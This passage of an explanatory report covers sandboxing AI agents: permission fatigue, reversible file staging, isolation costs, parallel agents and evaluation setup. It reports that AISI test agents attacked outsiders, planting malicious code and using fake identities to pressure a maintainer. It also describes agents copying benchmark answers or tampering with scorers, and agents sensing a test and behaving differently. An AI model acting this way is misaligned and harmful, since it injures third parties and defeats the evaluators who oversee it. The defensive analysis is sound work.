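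These 290 public reports can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many sessions produced them or how many similar losses went unreported. Claude Code may have the most reports because it has more users, or because its users are more likely to post about problems on GitHub. The 80 cases don't show that automatic approval is more dangerous than answering prompts, because there is no count of automatically approved sessions that ended well. People are also more likely to report a dramatic deletion than a small mistake, which probably inflates the 40% figure. And people can't report a leaked password if they never noticed the leak.

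The study therefore cannot be used to estimate the probability missing from Herley's calculation. It is much better evidence of how losses happen, including how people come to remove their own protection.

### From a failed command to full access

People usually lose isolation in stages, starting when the sandbox blocks something legitimate. Reported examples include software tests, project builds and access to graphics processors. The harness then offers to rerun the command outside the sandbox. The user agrees because they want the task finished and have no reason to suspect the command.

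Approving one request for more access does limited damage, but the next task needs the same kind of access, so the harness asks again. After enough of these prompts, the user looks for a way to stop them. The prompt itself often includes a button that allows similar commands from then on.

In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file just outside the project folder. Codex wrote a short script that checked whether the file existed, changed the word with a command called `sed -i`, and displayed the result. The approval prompt showed the whole script and included the option "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i".

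The user needed one change to one file, but the permission to run `sed -i` covered every text file the user could edit. A rule that allowed only the exact script would have been safe but useless, because Codex would probably never write the same script again. Its scripts in the researchers' tests were up to 330 characters long.

Even people who work at an AI company choose rules that are too broad. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. Python is a general programming language, so such a command can delete a folder, read a password or upload a file. One settings file permanently approved `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex session with no sandbox and no approval prompts.

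"Sizable minority" is imprecise, but many of OpenAI's staff must know what Python can do, so ignorance is unlikely to be the main explanation. Trębacz and colleagues blame constant requests, many of them for mundane network connections or simple scripts. People without programming experience face the same requests, and they may also think a rule about `python` permits only one harmless program.

Other users skip the rules and switch to full access. This solves the immediate problem, but they usually leave the protection off after they no longer need full access. In one of the 290 reports, a Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove some duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

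Each step is reasonable in Herley's terms, because the user gives up a remote benefit to avoid an immediate inconvenience. Together, though, the steps are a mistake, because a dozen small permissions can give an agent nearly full access that the user never decided to grant. Because a sandbox that is too loose causes no errors, nothing prompts the user to tighten it again. Neither study measured how many users go through every stage, so it is unclear how common the full sequence is.

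A harness could make people less likely to widen or switch off isolation by offering smaller permissions. When a sandbox blocks access to a file, the user could allow access to that file alone, and the permission could expire when the task ends. The user would still have to make a decision, but about a file they may recognise.

### Reviewing results instead of commands

Another approach is to let the agent run most commands without asking and have the user review the results. People may be better at this than at approving each command, just as Claude Code's users are more willing to reject a plan than a single action. But reviewing results protects the user only if bad results can be undone.

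Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS to make an agent's file changes reversible. This Linux software layer sits between the agent and the disk and combines three methods.

YoloFS first stages an agent's changes, storing them separately from the real files. Suppose an agent runs a script to renumber some lecture notes and the script also deletes the syllabus. The agent no longer sees the syllabus in the folder, but the real file is still on the disk. At the end of the session, YoloFS lists the files that the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted. The user can then commit the changes, which applies them to the real files, or abort, which discards them. The agent cannot commit changes itself.

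YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed. If the agent notices the missing syllabus, it can return to the previous snapshot and try another method, so a mistake in the middle of a long task doesn't ruin the earlier work.

Some actions cannot be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user about those as they arise, an approach called progressive permission. When a command tries to open a file that no rule covers, YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user which file it is and whether the command is trying to read or change it. The user can answer once or make a rule for that file or folder. The rule applies whatever command the agent uses, which avoids the problem with `sed -i`. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access. Users don't have to predict what a task will need, but they still have to judge some requests.

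The researchers tested whether agents would notice and reverse hidden damage. They prepared 11 small software projects, each with a routine command that secretly caused damage. One command, which was supposed to check code for errors, deleted two source files. In some projects the agent could have found the problem by reading a script, while in others the researchers hid it inside a compiled program.

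Without YoloFS, Claude Code and Copilot each let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects and asked the user in the remaining one, which was a different project for each. Gemini CLI caused damage in nine and failed to run the command in two. Codex's sandbox blocked the damaging commands, but Codex then asked to run them outside the sandbox. The prompts showed the commands but not the damage they would do, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

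With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in 8 of the 11 projects, although nobody had told it to look for any. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job, including when one script copied the source files to a new folder and deleted the originals. The real files were still intact, so a user could have rejected the changes.

This is promising, but the test was small, and YoloFS's developers designed it. Each project had at most 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion stood out more than it would among hundreds of changes. The models dated from early 2026, and newer ones may do better with or without YoloFS.

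The other experiment tested whether YoloFS interfered with ordinary work. It used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as reading, copying or deleting a file, inside or outside the project folder.

| Harness | Tasks completed | Prompts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

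YoloFS cut Claude Code's permission prompts by more than half without making it less successful. Codex with its ordinary sandbox needed as few prompts as YoloFS, but they were requests to run a whole command outside the sandbox, while each YoloFS prompt covered only one path. The tasks were much simpler than real work, which might require access to dozens of unfamiliar files.

No people took part in either experiment. A program answered the prompts, and it chose "allow" and "don't ask again" whenever it could. The results show that YoloFS can keep damage reversible and reduce interruptions, but not that users would spot the damage when they reviewed the changes.

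Reviewing changes also takes time. If the freelancer in the earlier example spent five minutes a day on it, that would add up to 20 hours a year, not much less than the 27 hours spent on prompts. That time would probably be better spent, because the freelancer would see what had happened to their files instead of guessing what a command might do. But someone in a hurry could learn to click "commit" as automatically as "allow".

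Staging also can't reverse effects outside the computer, such as a sent email or a completed purchase. If an agent reads a password and sends it to an attacker, aborting the session doesn't make it secret again. To prevent the leak, the user has to refuse access to the password beforehand, or the network has to block the transfer. YoloFS is a research system that runs only on Linux and has to be installed in the kernel, so few office workers could use it today.

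Even in a version for Windows or macOS, the list of changes might be hard for a non-engineer to interpret. A teacher would understand "Deleted: syllabus.docx", but a lawyer who read "Modified: contract.docx" would still have to find out which clause had changed. One of the researchers' examples contains the line "Modified: ~/.ssh/authorized_keys". An engineer would recognise that this change might let an attacker log in to the computer, but to most people it would look like one more settings file.

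## What isolation costs and how many agents it lets one person run

Isolation blocks some tasks and uses computer time, memory and disk space, and somebody has to set it up and repair it. Engineers usually measure the delays it causes, but most are too short for an agent's user to notice. Failed tasks and repairs take far more of a person's time. Isolation also saves time by removing approval prompts, so one person can run many more agents at once.

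### Start-up time

A process sandbox starts almost instantly because it only restricts a program that the computer would run anyway. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) timed a command that prints one line of text, on a computer with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor and 8 GB of memory. Their process sandbox added about 5 milliseconds. Docker took about 44 times as long to run the command, roughly a quarter of a second. A table in the paper also gives a rough figure of 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap's start-up.

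Stronger isolation takes longer to start. In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Moore and Zenla (2025) tested several systems on a server with an eight-core Intel Xeon processor and 16 GB of memory. Docker started in 0.57 seconds and gVisor in 0.68. Kata Containers took 1.9 seconds and Firecracker 2.4. Both use small VMs, which leave out most of a full VM's simulated hardware. Moore and Zenla work for Edera, whose own system competes with these, so they had a reason to make the others look slow, but they reported that Docker and gVisor started faster than Edera.

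Published startup times for the same system can differ widely because researchers time different steps. Wang and Zheng list Firecracker's startup time as about 100 milliseconds. Moore and Zenla explain that their figure is higher than an earlier published one because it includes starting the container inside the VM. The longer figure is more useful here, since an agent can't run a command until both the VM and the container are ready.

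Measurements of full VMs are harder to find. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) puts their start-up time at "often tens of seconds" but doesn't measure it. Betts and colleagues rejected VMs for Cursor on the Mac because of their start-up delay and memory use.

A VM that fails to start is worse than a slow one. Anthropic originally ran all of Claude Cowork inside its VM, so any start-up failure made the product unusable. It then moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution in the VM, so Claude can now respond and help the user find the problem even if the VM fails to start.

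These times also leave out most of the time spent loading what a task needs. In *CUA-Sandbox* (2026), a Docker container with a large web environment took 12.3 seconds to launch. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) reports that preparing a software project took 89 seconds with containers and 24 without them. *Readie* (2026) attributes such delays to fetching and loading packages and data, and shortens them by starting from a saved copy of memory with the packages already loaded.

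*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the slowest case. The study ran Claude Code on 144 programming tasks, each in its own container, on a 24-core machine with 128 GB of memory. Starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total time. Most of that startup time was spent changing file ownership throughout very large container images, the packages of files that containers start from. Using a small image or keeping a container open between tasks would avoid much of this delay.

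### Speed once running

Isolation hardly slows a program that mostly calculates. When Moore and Zenla had each system search for prime numbers, gVisor and Kata ran within 1% of Docker's speed. But Firecracker ran at half speed, probably because it used its four processor cores poorly.

Programs that make many requests to the kernel can slow down much more, especially in gVisor, which intercepts those requests. In a test of a simple web server, Docker took 15 milliseconds and gVisor took 220. Process sandboxes slow these programs less. Wang and Zheng found that Redis, a fast database, ran as quickly in their sandbox as with no isolation, but at about 76% of that speed in Docker.

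These differences would matter to a company with a busy website, because a slower server handles fewer visitors, but an agent typically makes a few requests and then waits for its model.

### Next to the wait for the model

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 430,000 tool calls, which are actions such as running a command or reading a file. The calls came from 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The median wait for the model was 5.7 seconds, while the median tool call took 0.3 seconds. The average user request took 4.3 minutes and involved 10.8 tool calls.

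The next table compares start-up times with that average request. The 30 seconds for a full VM is an assumption, and the other figures come from two different machines, so the figures support only a rough comparison.

| Isolation | Start-up | Added to the request if it starts once | Added if it starts again for every tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (bubblewrap) | 0.03 seconds | Under 0.1% | 0.1% |
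| Container (Docker) | 0.57 seconds | 0.2% | 2% |
| Container with gVisor | 0.68 seconds | 0.3% | 3% |
| Small VM (Kata) | 1.9 seconds | 0.7% | 8% |
| Small VM (Firecracker) | 2.4 seconds | 0.9% | 10% |
| Full VM | 30 seconds | 12% | 126% |

A harness can therefore create a new process sandbox for every command without the user noticing. A full VM should start once and keep running, perhaps all day.

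A slowdown matters more for long commands. Only 4% of the tool calls that Zhu and colleagues recorded lasted more than a minute, but they took up 85% of all tool time. These long calls are why tools accounted for about 60% of the average request's time, even though the typical tool call was much shorter than the typical wait for the model. Some long commands run much slower under isolation. In Moore and Zenla's tests, building the Linux kernel took at least one and a half times as long in gVisor or Kata as in Docker.

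Some office tasks keep the computer busy, as building a kernel does. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that coding agents spent most of their time waiting for the model and web-search agents spent most of theirs waiting for remote services. Agents that answered questions from a large local collection of documents spent most of their time searching it. A lawyer whose agent searches a large archive of case files is therefore more likely to notice a slow sandbox than someone who asks an agent to book travel.

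### Memory and disk

While an agent waits for its model, the processor is mostly idle but the agent's programs stay in memory. In tests by Zheng, Yang and colleagues, Claude Code used about 185 MB when it wasn't running anything demanding. Commands such as software tests could raise a container's memory use to between 2 and 4 GB, usually for a second or two. Processor use averaged less than a seventh of one core. If every container needs room for its peak, the 128 GB machine can hold only 32 to 64 of them, and most of its processing power goes unused.

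Lighter work needs much less memory. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports about 50 MB per container at rest and 200 MB at peak. A container can return memory to the computer between bursts of work, while a VM often keeps a fixed amount for as long as it is running.

A computer can hold more agents if they share memory on the assumption that they won't all reach peak use at once. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that when they do, commands run more slowly, and an agent that relies on timing measurements can draw the wrong conclusions. Some agents' benchmark scores went up and others went down. This is a serious problem for parallel test runs, but for most office work it only means a longer wait.

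TideSand reduces the problem by holding back a model's reply until the computer has room to run the next command. It also moves an idle sandbox's memory to disk and restores it just before the agent needs it. These methods, which ordinary desktop agents don't offer, let the same hardware complete 3.8 to 10 times as much work as it did with a fixed reservation for every sandbox.

Disk space can also run out. Zheng, Yang and colleagues used container images that averaged 3.5 GB, and the images for 111 tasks filled 456 GB, more than many laptops have free. Tasks that share one general-purpose image need far less space. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* used a shared image of 1.1 GB, and the agent installed anything else it needed.

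### Failed tasks and repairs

*Flowsh* (2026) measured how often a sandbox prevents an agent from finishing ordinary work. An agent running on GPT-6.2 Sol attempted 17 tasks in a simulated office, such as managing email and planning a week, three times each. With almost no restrictions, it completed 96.1% of the runs. In a standard sandbox based on Claude Code's settings, it completed 76.5%, mainly because the sandbox blocked network access that the tasks required. In a strict sandbox with a read-only disk and very little network access, it completed 47.1%.

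Seventeen tasks are too few for a precise estimate. But if isolation causes anywhere near one task in five to fail, that matters much more than any start-up delay. A user who spends ten minutes redoing a failed task loses as much time as 250 Firecracker start-ups take.

The rules, more than the sandbox itself, seem to cause this loss. Flowsh also runs commands in bubblewrap, but it tracks what each command has read. It intervenes when, for example, a command has read both confidential files and untrusted material, such as a stranger's email, and then tries to contact an outside address. Flowsh completed 88.2% of the runs with 1.2 approvals per completed task, compared with 5.7 for the standard sandbox. The harness had to request approval for anything the sandbox couldn't guarantee was safe, so these approval counts are higher than in everyday use. However, the researchers labeled the files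 in each task, and an office worker would need somebody to do the same.

Setup and repair also take time. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed 68 people who used coding agents, of whom 33 had used some form of isolation. The most common complaints among those 33 concerned work for the user:

- Eight had to set up their tools, settings and logins again inside the sandbox.
- Eight had trouble with network connections.
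- Seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox.
- Five found it confusing to manage several sandboxes.
- Four said the sandbox was slow or slowed down their computer.

Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty. Prasakis calls the survey informal. A third of the respondents worked in security, so people without technical training would probably struggle more. The survey didn't record how many hours the problems took, but one hour spent fixing a sandbox is as long as 1,500 Firecracker start-ups.

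### What parallel agents need kept apart

Waiting for an agent is a good reason to start another. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers at Microsoft's research organisation who often did this. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four.

Agents that work side by side can interfere with each other even when each would be harmless alone. If two agents edit the same folder, one can overwrite the other's changes. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) warns that these failures are silent, because an agent doesn't notice when a file has changed since the agent last read it.

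Programmers usually prevent this with Git worktrees. A worktree is an extra copy of a project's files, kept in its own folder, that shares the project's history with the other copies. Each agent edits its own copy, and Git reports any conflicts when someone combines the results.

Giving each agent a separate worktree works better than telling agents to stay out of each other's way. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compared the two approaches on a benchmark called PaperBench. A single agent scored 57.2%, several agents sharing a folder with instructions to avoid conflicts scored 55.5%, and agents in separate worktrees scored 63.3%. On a second benchmark, where the files made it clearer how to divide the work, a single agent scored 53.1%, agents sharing a folder scored 56.1%, and agents in separate worktrees scored 59.1%.

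Worktrees can also save time. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), four agents in separate worktrees finished 3.2 to 3.9 times as fast as one agent. The researchers estimated the single-agent time by adding up the four agents' working times, which assumes that one agent would have done exactly the same work.

A worktree separates the agents' files but little else. Two agents might both try to start a website preview on the same network port, the number that directs a connection to a particular program. The second preview may fail to start, or its agent may check the first agent's website by mistake. If both agents use the same database, one can delete records that the other needs.

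| What agents may share | Does a worktree separate it? | Does a container or VM separate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Project files | Yes | Only if each has its own copy of the folder |
| Installed packages | Only packages stored in the project folder | Yes |
| Network ports | No | Yes, for programs inside it |
| Databases | Only a database stored in the project folder | Yes, if each runs its own database |
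| Credentials | No | Only if each has different ones |

Programmers can fix some of these problems without a container, for example by giving each worktree its own range of ports and a temporary database. For stronger separation, they can put each worktree in its own container or VM.

Worktrees can also share permissions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code blocks an agent in a worktree from editing the main copy of the project. But if the user clicks "don't ask again" for a shell command in one worktree, that approval normally applies in all the project's worktrees, so a user who trusts one agent with a command may give the same permission to four others.

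Credentials take the most care, because a VM doesn't limit what an agent can do with an online account. In *Agentic coding techniques*, a programmer runs each sandbox in its own VM and gives it a GitHub token that works only for the current project. An agent can then work for 45 minutes without asking for approval, and if it goes wrong it can't reach the programmer's other projects. The programmer calls setting up these tokens "pretty complicated".

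People who don't use Git can give each agent its own copy of a folder. This protects the originals, but someone then has to combine the results. Git can merge two sets of changes to plain text, but not to Word documents or spreadsheets. An office worker should therefore give each agent different documents, not different parts of the same one.

### A limit on parallel agents

Once agents no longer interfere with each other, the number one person can run depends mainly on memory and attention. A simple upper limit is the smaller of these two numbers:

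- memory available ÷ memory per agent
- 3,600 ÷ (actions per hour × share needing approval × seconds per approval)

The second calculation divides an hour by the time one agent's approvals take in that hour. If an agent takes 100 actions an hour and each one needs a 30-second approval, its approvals take 50 minutes of the person's hour, so the person can attend to 1.2 agents.

Trębacz and colleagues published an internal OpenAI snapshot in which only 7.2% of actions needed approval with the sandbox. At that rate, approvals for one agent take 3.6 minutes an hour, so one person can attend to about 17 agents.

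Now suppose the agents run on a laptop with 12 GB of free memory and each needs a VM with 4 GB. The laptop can run only three, so memory is the limit. Approving their actions would take about 11 minutes an hour. If every action needed approval, it would take two and a half hours for every hour the agents worked, which one person couldn't do.

All these inputs are assumptions except the 7.2%, which comes from one company's staff. The agents that Zhu and colleagues recorded took about 150 actions per hour of active work. At that rate, the approval limits fall from 1.2 to 0.8 agents and from 17 to 11. At the original 100 actions an hour, the person could attend to four agents if office work raised the share of actions needing approval to 30%.

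Isolation can therefore slow an agent's commands slightly and still help the agent finish sooner, because the agent spends less time waiting for a person. That person can also run more agents, up to the limit set by memory. Process sandboxes offer weaker protection than stronger forms of isolation, but if they reduced the memory each agent needed to 1 GB, the same laptop could hold 12 agents. Moving agents to the cloud removes the laptop's memory limit.

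Approvals may not be the limit for long either. When a second model reviewed the requests in OpenAI's snapshot, only 3 actions in 10,000 needed the user's approval. At that rate, the formula would give an absurd 4,000 agents per person, because it leaves out the time somebody still has to spend checking what they produce.

Suppose each agent finishes two tasks an hour and each result takes 10 minutes to check. With 3.6 minutes of approvals, each agent needs nearly 24 minutes of the person's time every hour, so one person could keep up with two agents but not three. Someone who skipped the checks could run more, but would be relying on the agents' own reports of their work.

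Checking agents' work is hard to speed up. Zhu and colleagues found that models typically wrote 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, while Long and colleagues put an adult's reading speed at about 5. Long and colleagues also tested a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention but didn't make it easier to judge their work. With it, 16 developers completed coding tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised about one more agent at their busiest. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent.

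The formula also assumes that approval requests arrive evenly, but several agents may ask at once, and all but one must wait. Someone running close to the maximum number of agents would spend nearly the whole hour answering prompts.

Extra agents also help less when tasks depend on one another. Suppose 40% of a job has to happen in order, such as agreeing on the structure of a report before drafting it and combining the chapters afterwards. If agents can divide the rest perfectly, three of them finish the job 1.7 times as fast as one, and 17 finish it only 2.3 times as fast. Separate VMs also won't stop agents from repeating a mistake made in an earlier step they build on.

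## Isolation for people who test AI tools

Testing an AI tool can mean running a trial or an evaluation. In a trial, a person tries an unfamiliar tool before deciding whether to adopt it, and isolation mainly has to protect that person. In an evaluation, agents attempt many set tasks and someone scores the results. Isolation then also affects the score, so a wrong setting can make an agent look better or worse than it is.

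### A safe trial

In *Running a Bot on Your Computer*, Oliveira imagines asking an agent to summarise a file called `expenses.csv`. The file is in the Downloads folder with a bank statement and a tax return, so an agent that can open the folder can read all three. Making the folder read-only wouldn't keep the other two private. Oliveira's solution is to copy the spreadsheet into a new folder and give the agent access only to that folder.

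A cautious tester can treat the whole computer as disposable. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) advises against running OpenClaw on an ordinary personal or work computer. It recommends using a dedicated VM or a separate device and treating that as disposable.

For somebody who has never set up a VM, the easiest choice is probably an old laptop that has been erased. The tester shouldn't sign in to it with their usual Apple or Microsoft account, because that could bring back the files and passwords they just removed. They could also use Windows Sandbox if their edition of Windows includes it. Its empty desktop is what a trial needs, though it made Sandbox useless for Codex, and everything in it disappears when the tester closes it. Some suppliers also host their agents. Anthropic, for example, lets Claude subscribers run Claude Code in a VM that it manages.

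| Step | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Use a spare computer, a disposable VM or a hosted version | Files and programs on the tester's own computer | Other devices on the same network, and anything the tester uploads |
| Supply copied or invented data | The original files | The contents of any real file the tester copied |
| Create a new account with limited rights | The tester's own email, documents and contacts | Anything the new account can do, such as emailing strangers |
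| Use a browser with no saved passwords | Accounts the agent could otherwise enter | Any account the tester signs in to during the trial |
| Set a spending cap | The tester's money, above the cap | Anything harmful that costs nothing |
| Delete everything afterwards | Data and access that someone could misuse later | Copies that have already left the machine |

Invented data is safer than copied data because the agent sends what it reads to the company that runs the model, which Anthropic points out happens with or without a sandbox. A doctor who copies a patient's record onto a spare laptop and lets an agent read it there has protected the original from damage but has still disclosed the record to that company.

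The browser needs its own step because a password manager protects only the password. If the tester is already signed in to a mailbox, an agent that controls the browser can read and send messages without knowing the password. Oliveira suggests using a test account for any task that needs email, and limiting both spending and repeated runs so that one mistake doesn't recur overnight. If the model's supplier offers a spending cap, the tester should set it in their account there, because an agent may be able to change its own settings.

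Erasing the laptop may not end an attacker's access. Microsoft describes attackers who keep their access through permissions the agent obtained for an online account, or through tasks they scheduled for later. Both remain after the laptop is erased if they are stored online. The tester should first revoke the tool's permission in each account, then cancel its access keys, and only then close the accounts and erase the laptop.

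A trial like this shows whether the tool is useful, but it is weak evidence that the tool is safe, because the tester has removed most of what it could harm. The tool may also do worse at real work, because real data is usually messier than invented data. If the trial goes well, the tester can add real folders and accounts one at a time, starting with those that matter least. This fits joint advice from May 2026, in which several countries' cyber security agencies said that agents should ideally do only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks (Biometric Update, *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*).

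### One run in Inspect

An evaluation repeats such a task many times, so it needs software to create the environments and record the results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, developed the open-source framework Inspect for this purpose with the company Meridian Labs. The framework's guide, AISI's *Inspect*, lists more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

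Suppose an accountant wants to compare three models on 40 invented folders of receipts, each with a known correct total. A run with one of the models works like this:

1. The tester types a command that names the test and the model. Inspect starts as an ordinary program on the tester's computer.
2. For each folder, Inspect creates a new container and copies the receipts into it.
3. Inspect sends the instructions to the model over the internet, using a key that identifies the tester's account with the model's supplier.
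4. The model proposes a command, such as one that adds up a column. Inspect runs it inside the container and sends the output back to the model.
5. This continues until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit, which the tester can set on messages, tokens, time or cost.
6. A scorer, here a short program that looks for the correct total in the answer, records the result. Inspect then deletes the container.

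Inspect contacts the model from outside the container, so the container needs no network connection and no copy of the key. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* gives security as one reason for this design, since everything that happens in the sandbox starts with a command from outside it.

According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, however, the code for tools, agents and scorers runs in the main Inspect program, and only the work it explicitly passes to the container runs there. Someone who downloads and runs a stranger's evaluation therefore gives that code the same access to files that they have.

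Inspect has two built-in sandbox options, `docker` and `local`. With `docker`, commands can access only the container's files and, by default, have no network access. Inspect also blocks a container's write access to host folders unless the tester overrides this. But a tester who supplies their own Docker configuration file replaces Inspect's default settings, including the one that turns the network off. Unless the new file also turns it off, the agent can reach the internet, and the test runs without an error.

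The `local` option provides no isolation. Commands run as the current user in the same file system as Inspect, and AISI's *Sandboxes* restricts its use to evaluations already running inside another sandbox. Anyone who can't install Docker would be tempted to use it, because the setting is still called "sandbox" and the test works.

The computer needs Python, Inspect, Docker, and a software package for each model supplier to run the accountant's test. Inspect requires at least version 24.0.6 of Docker's engine and version 2.21.0 of Compose, the part of Docker that reads configuration files. AISI warns that Inspect checks for the features it needs but not for missing security updates.

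By default, Inspect runs up to two Docker sandboxes per processor at once, so the maximum on a laptop with eight processors is 16. A separate limit on simultaneous tasks may keep the number lower. Sixteen sandboxes may need more memory than the laptop has, and some tasks might fail for that reason alone.

### What an expert needs help with

The accountant has the expertise to invent realistic receipts, calculate the correct totals, and judge whether a wrong answer was a small slip or a serious error. Inspect has a web-based viewer for reading what each agent did. But somebody has to write the test in Python, install Docker, configure the containers, and work out why a run failed.

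A coding agent can do much of this, and AISI publishes a version of Inspect's documentation for AI models. But the accountant would then depend on the coding agent to build a sandbox they can't inspect. They could at least add a practice task in which the tested agent tries to open a web page from the command line. If the page opens when the network should be off, the configuration is wrong.

Hosted services remove different parts of the work. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes* connects Inspect to two cloud companies, Daytona and Modal, that supply the sandboxes. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has built a platform called Hawk. Testers describe the evaluation in a settings file, and Hawk creates the sandboxes, manages the model keys and displays the results on a website, according to METR's *Inspect Hawk*. Prime Intellect, an AI infrastructure company, lets people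 start a test from a web page. Its *Hosted Evaluations* says the tester chooses a model, the number of examples and the number of attempts at each, then watches the progress online.

| Service | What the tester no longer needs | What somebody still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect Sandboxes | Docker on their own computer | Install Inspect, write the test and open a cloud account |
| Hawk | Their own sandboxes and model keys | Set up Hawk on Amazon's cloud, write the test and fill in a settings file |
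| Prime Intellect | Any local installation, if they use the web page | Write and publish the test, give the tester write access to it and arrange payment |

All of these still require some work by an engineer. Setting up Hawk requires Docker and an Amazon cloud account, and someone has to build about 12 container images, according to METR's *Getting started*. But an engineer can do that once for a whole organisation. Prime Intellect's web page comes closest to being usable by an expert alone, if someone has already built the test. Even then, a run may fail because of a missing permission or a fault in the test's code. Prime Intellect recommends starting with a very small run, such as five examples with one attempt each, which would reveal many of these problems cheaply.

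### When an agent can reach too much

In July 2026, the same month isolation failed in an OpenAI evaluation, AISI discovered that its own test agents had acted against people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had left internet access open so that agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

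The exercise ran in VMs, and no agent broke out of one. The VMs protected AISI's other systems but couldn't protect strangers whom the agents could reach through a connection AISI had allowed. The numbers are weak evidence about ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and some prompts wrongly implied that the task was impossible within its limits. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation.

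Weak isolation can also make an agent's test score unreliable. Many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) have their answers on public websites. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a paper on running many benchmarks in one system, describes how an agent with internet access can look up a task by its identifier and copy the answer. It also describes how an agent that shares a container with the scoring program can alter the software the scorer depends on, so that every answer passes.

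These problems are hard to notice because the scores look plausible, and they are easy to leave unfixed. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) examined tests in which agents repair security flaws, and found none that enforced isolation at the network level. If a flaw was repaired years ago, a web search can lead the agent straight to the published repair.

Keeping the scorer outside the agent's container prevents the tampering, and *DuMateBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer work, does this. Inspect also does this by default, but a scorer there that runs its checks inside the container loses much of that protection. With the container's network off, the agent may still be able to find the answers online, because some suppliers offer web search that runs on their own servers. METR's *Isolation Levels* warns that a sandbox's network rules don't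 affect this search, so the accountant would have to turn it off separately.

### When isolation makes the task harder

An agent can also fail because the sandbox withheld something the task required. In Hawk's strict mode, the tester's list of allowed sites replaces the list that came with the task. METR explains that if the tester forgets a site, the agent's connections to it fail and Hawk doesn't report an error. The score is the same as if the agent had been incompetent. Bubblewrap and web browsers that rely on a similar feature also fail inside some of Hawk's stronger sandboxes, as Bubblewrap can in an ordinary container.

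When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, its scores didn't match the official ones. The company's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the difference to memory limits. Anthropic's containers stopped as soon as they exceeded a task's recommended memory, even briefly, while the official leaderboard used a service that allowed short peaks.

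Anthropic then repeated the benchmark with the same model and harness under six resource settings. The infrastructure caused 5.8% of attempts to fail with strict limits and 0.5% with no limits. The overall score was 6 percentage points higher with no limits. In many published rankings, the best models are separated by less than that.

Only part of the 6 points came from repairing the fault. Allowing three times the recommended resources reduced infrastructure failures to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the extra memory made the test easier. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a lot of software, which used up a small container's memory before they had written any of the solution. With more memory, the same approach worked. So a tester can't remove the problem by making every container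 as large as possible. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each container a certain amount of memory and stopping it only when it exceeds a higher limit, with the two close enough that scores are about the same at either level.

Faults of this kind may distort scores more than rankings. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, including faults in instructions and scoring as well as environments. Correcting them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but barely changed the agents' ranking. Someone choosing between two tools can therefore rely on the results more than someone who needs to know whether a tool is good enough to use.

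A strict sandbox may also change how an agent behaves. AISI put OpenClaw in a sandbox with almost no outside access and asked it to find out where it was. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that the agent identified the institute, worked out an employee's full name from a username in the network settings, and concluded that it was in a test. An agent that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual, or deliberately do worse. Removing every clue may not help, because an unnaturally empty computer is also a clue. A journalist who wants to test a company's agent anonymously would need to keep their name out of the computer's accounts and settings.

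Running a known correct solution in an environment before testing any agent is a good way to find out whether the environment is too strict. If that solution fails, the fault is in the environment or the scorer. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* reports that several published benchmarks failed this check, usually because outside software had changed since publication. The check doesn't detect cheating, so somebody also has to read a sample of the agents' successful attempts. A subject expert may be the best person to do this, since they can recognise a correct answer that an agent reached without doing the necessary work.

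### What to report about isolation

AISI's guidance on choosing a sandbox divides isolation into tools, host and network. Those headings also suit a published report, with resources and failures added:

- Tools: the harness and its version, the tools the agent could use, and whether they included the supplier's own web search. Changes in the harness's settings alone moved pass rates by up to 20% in the study of security repairs.
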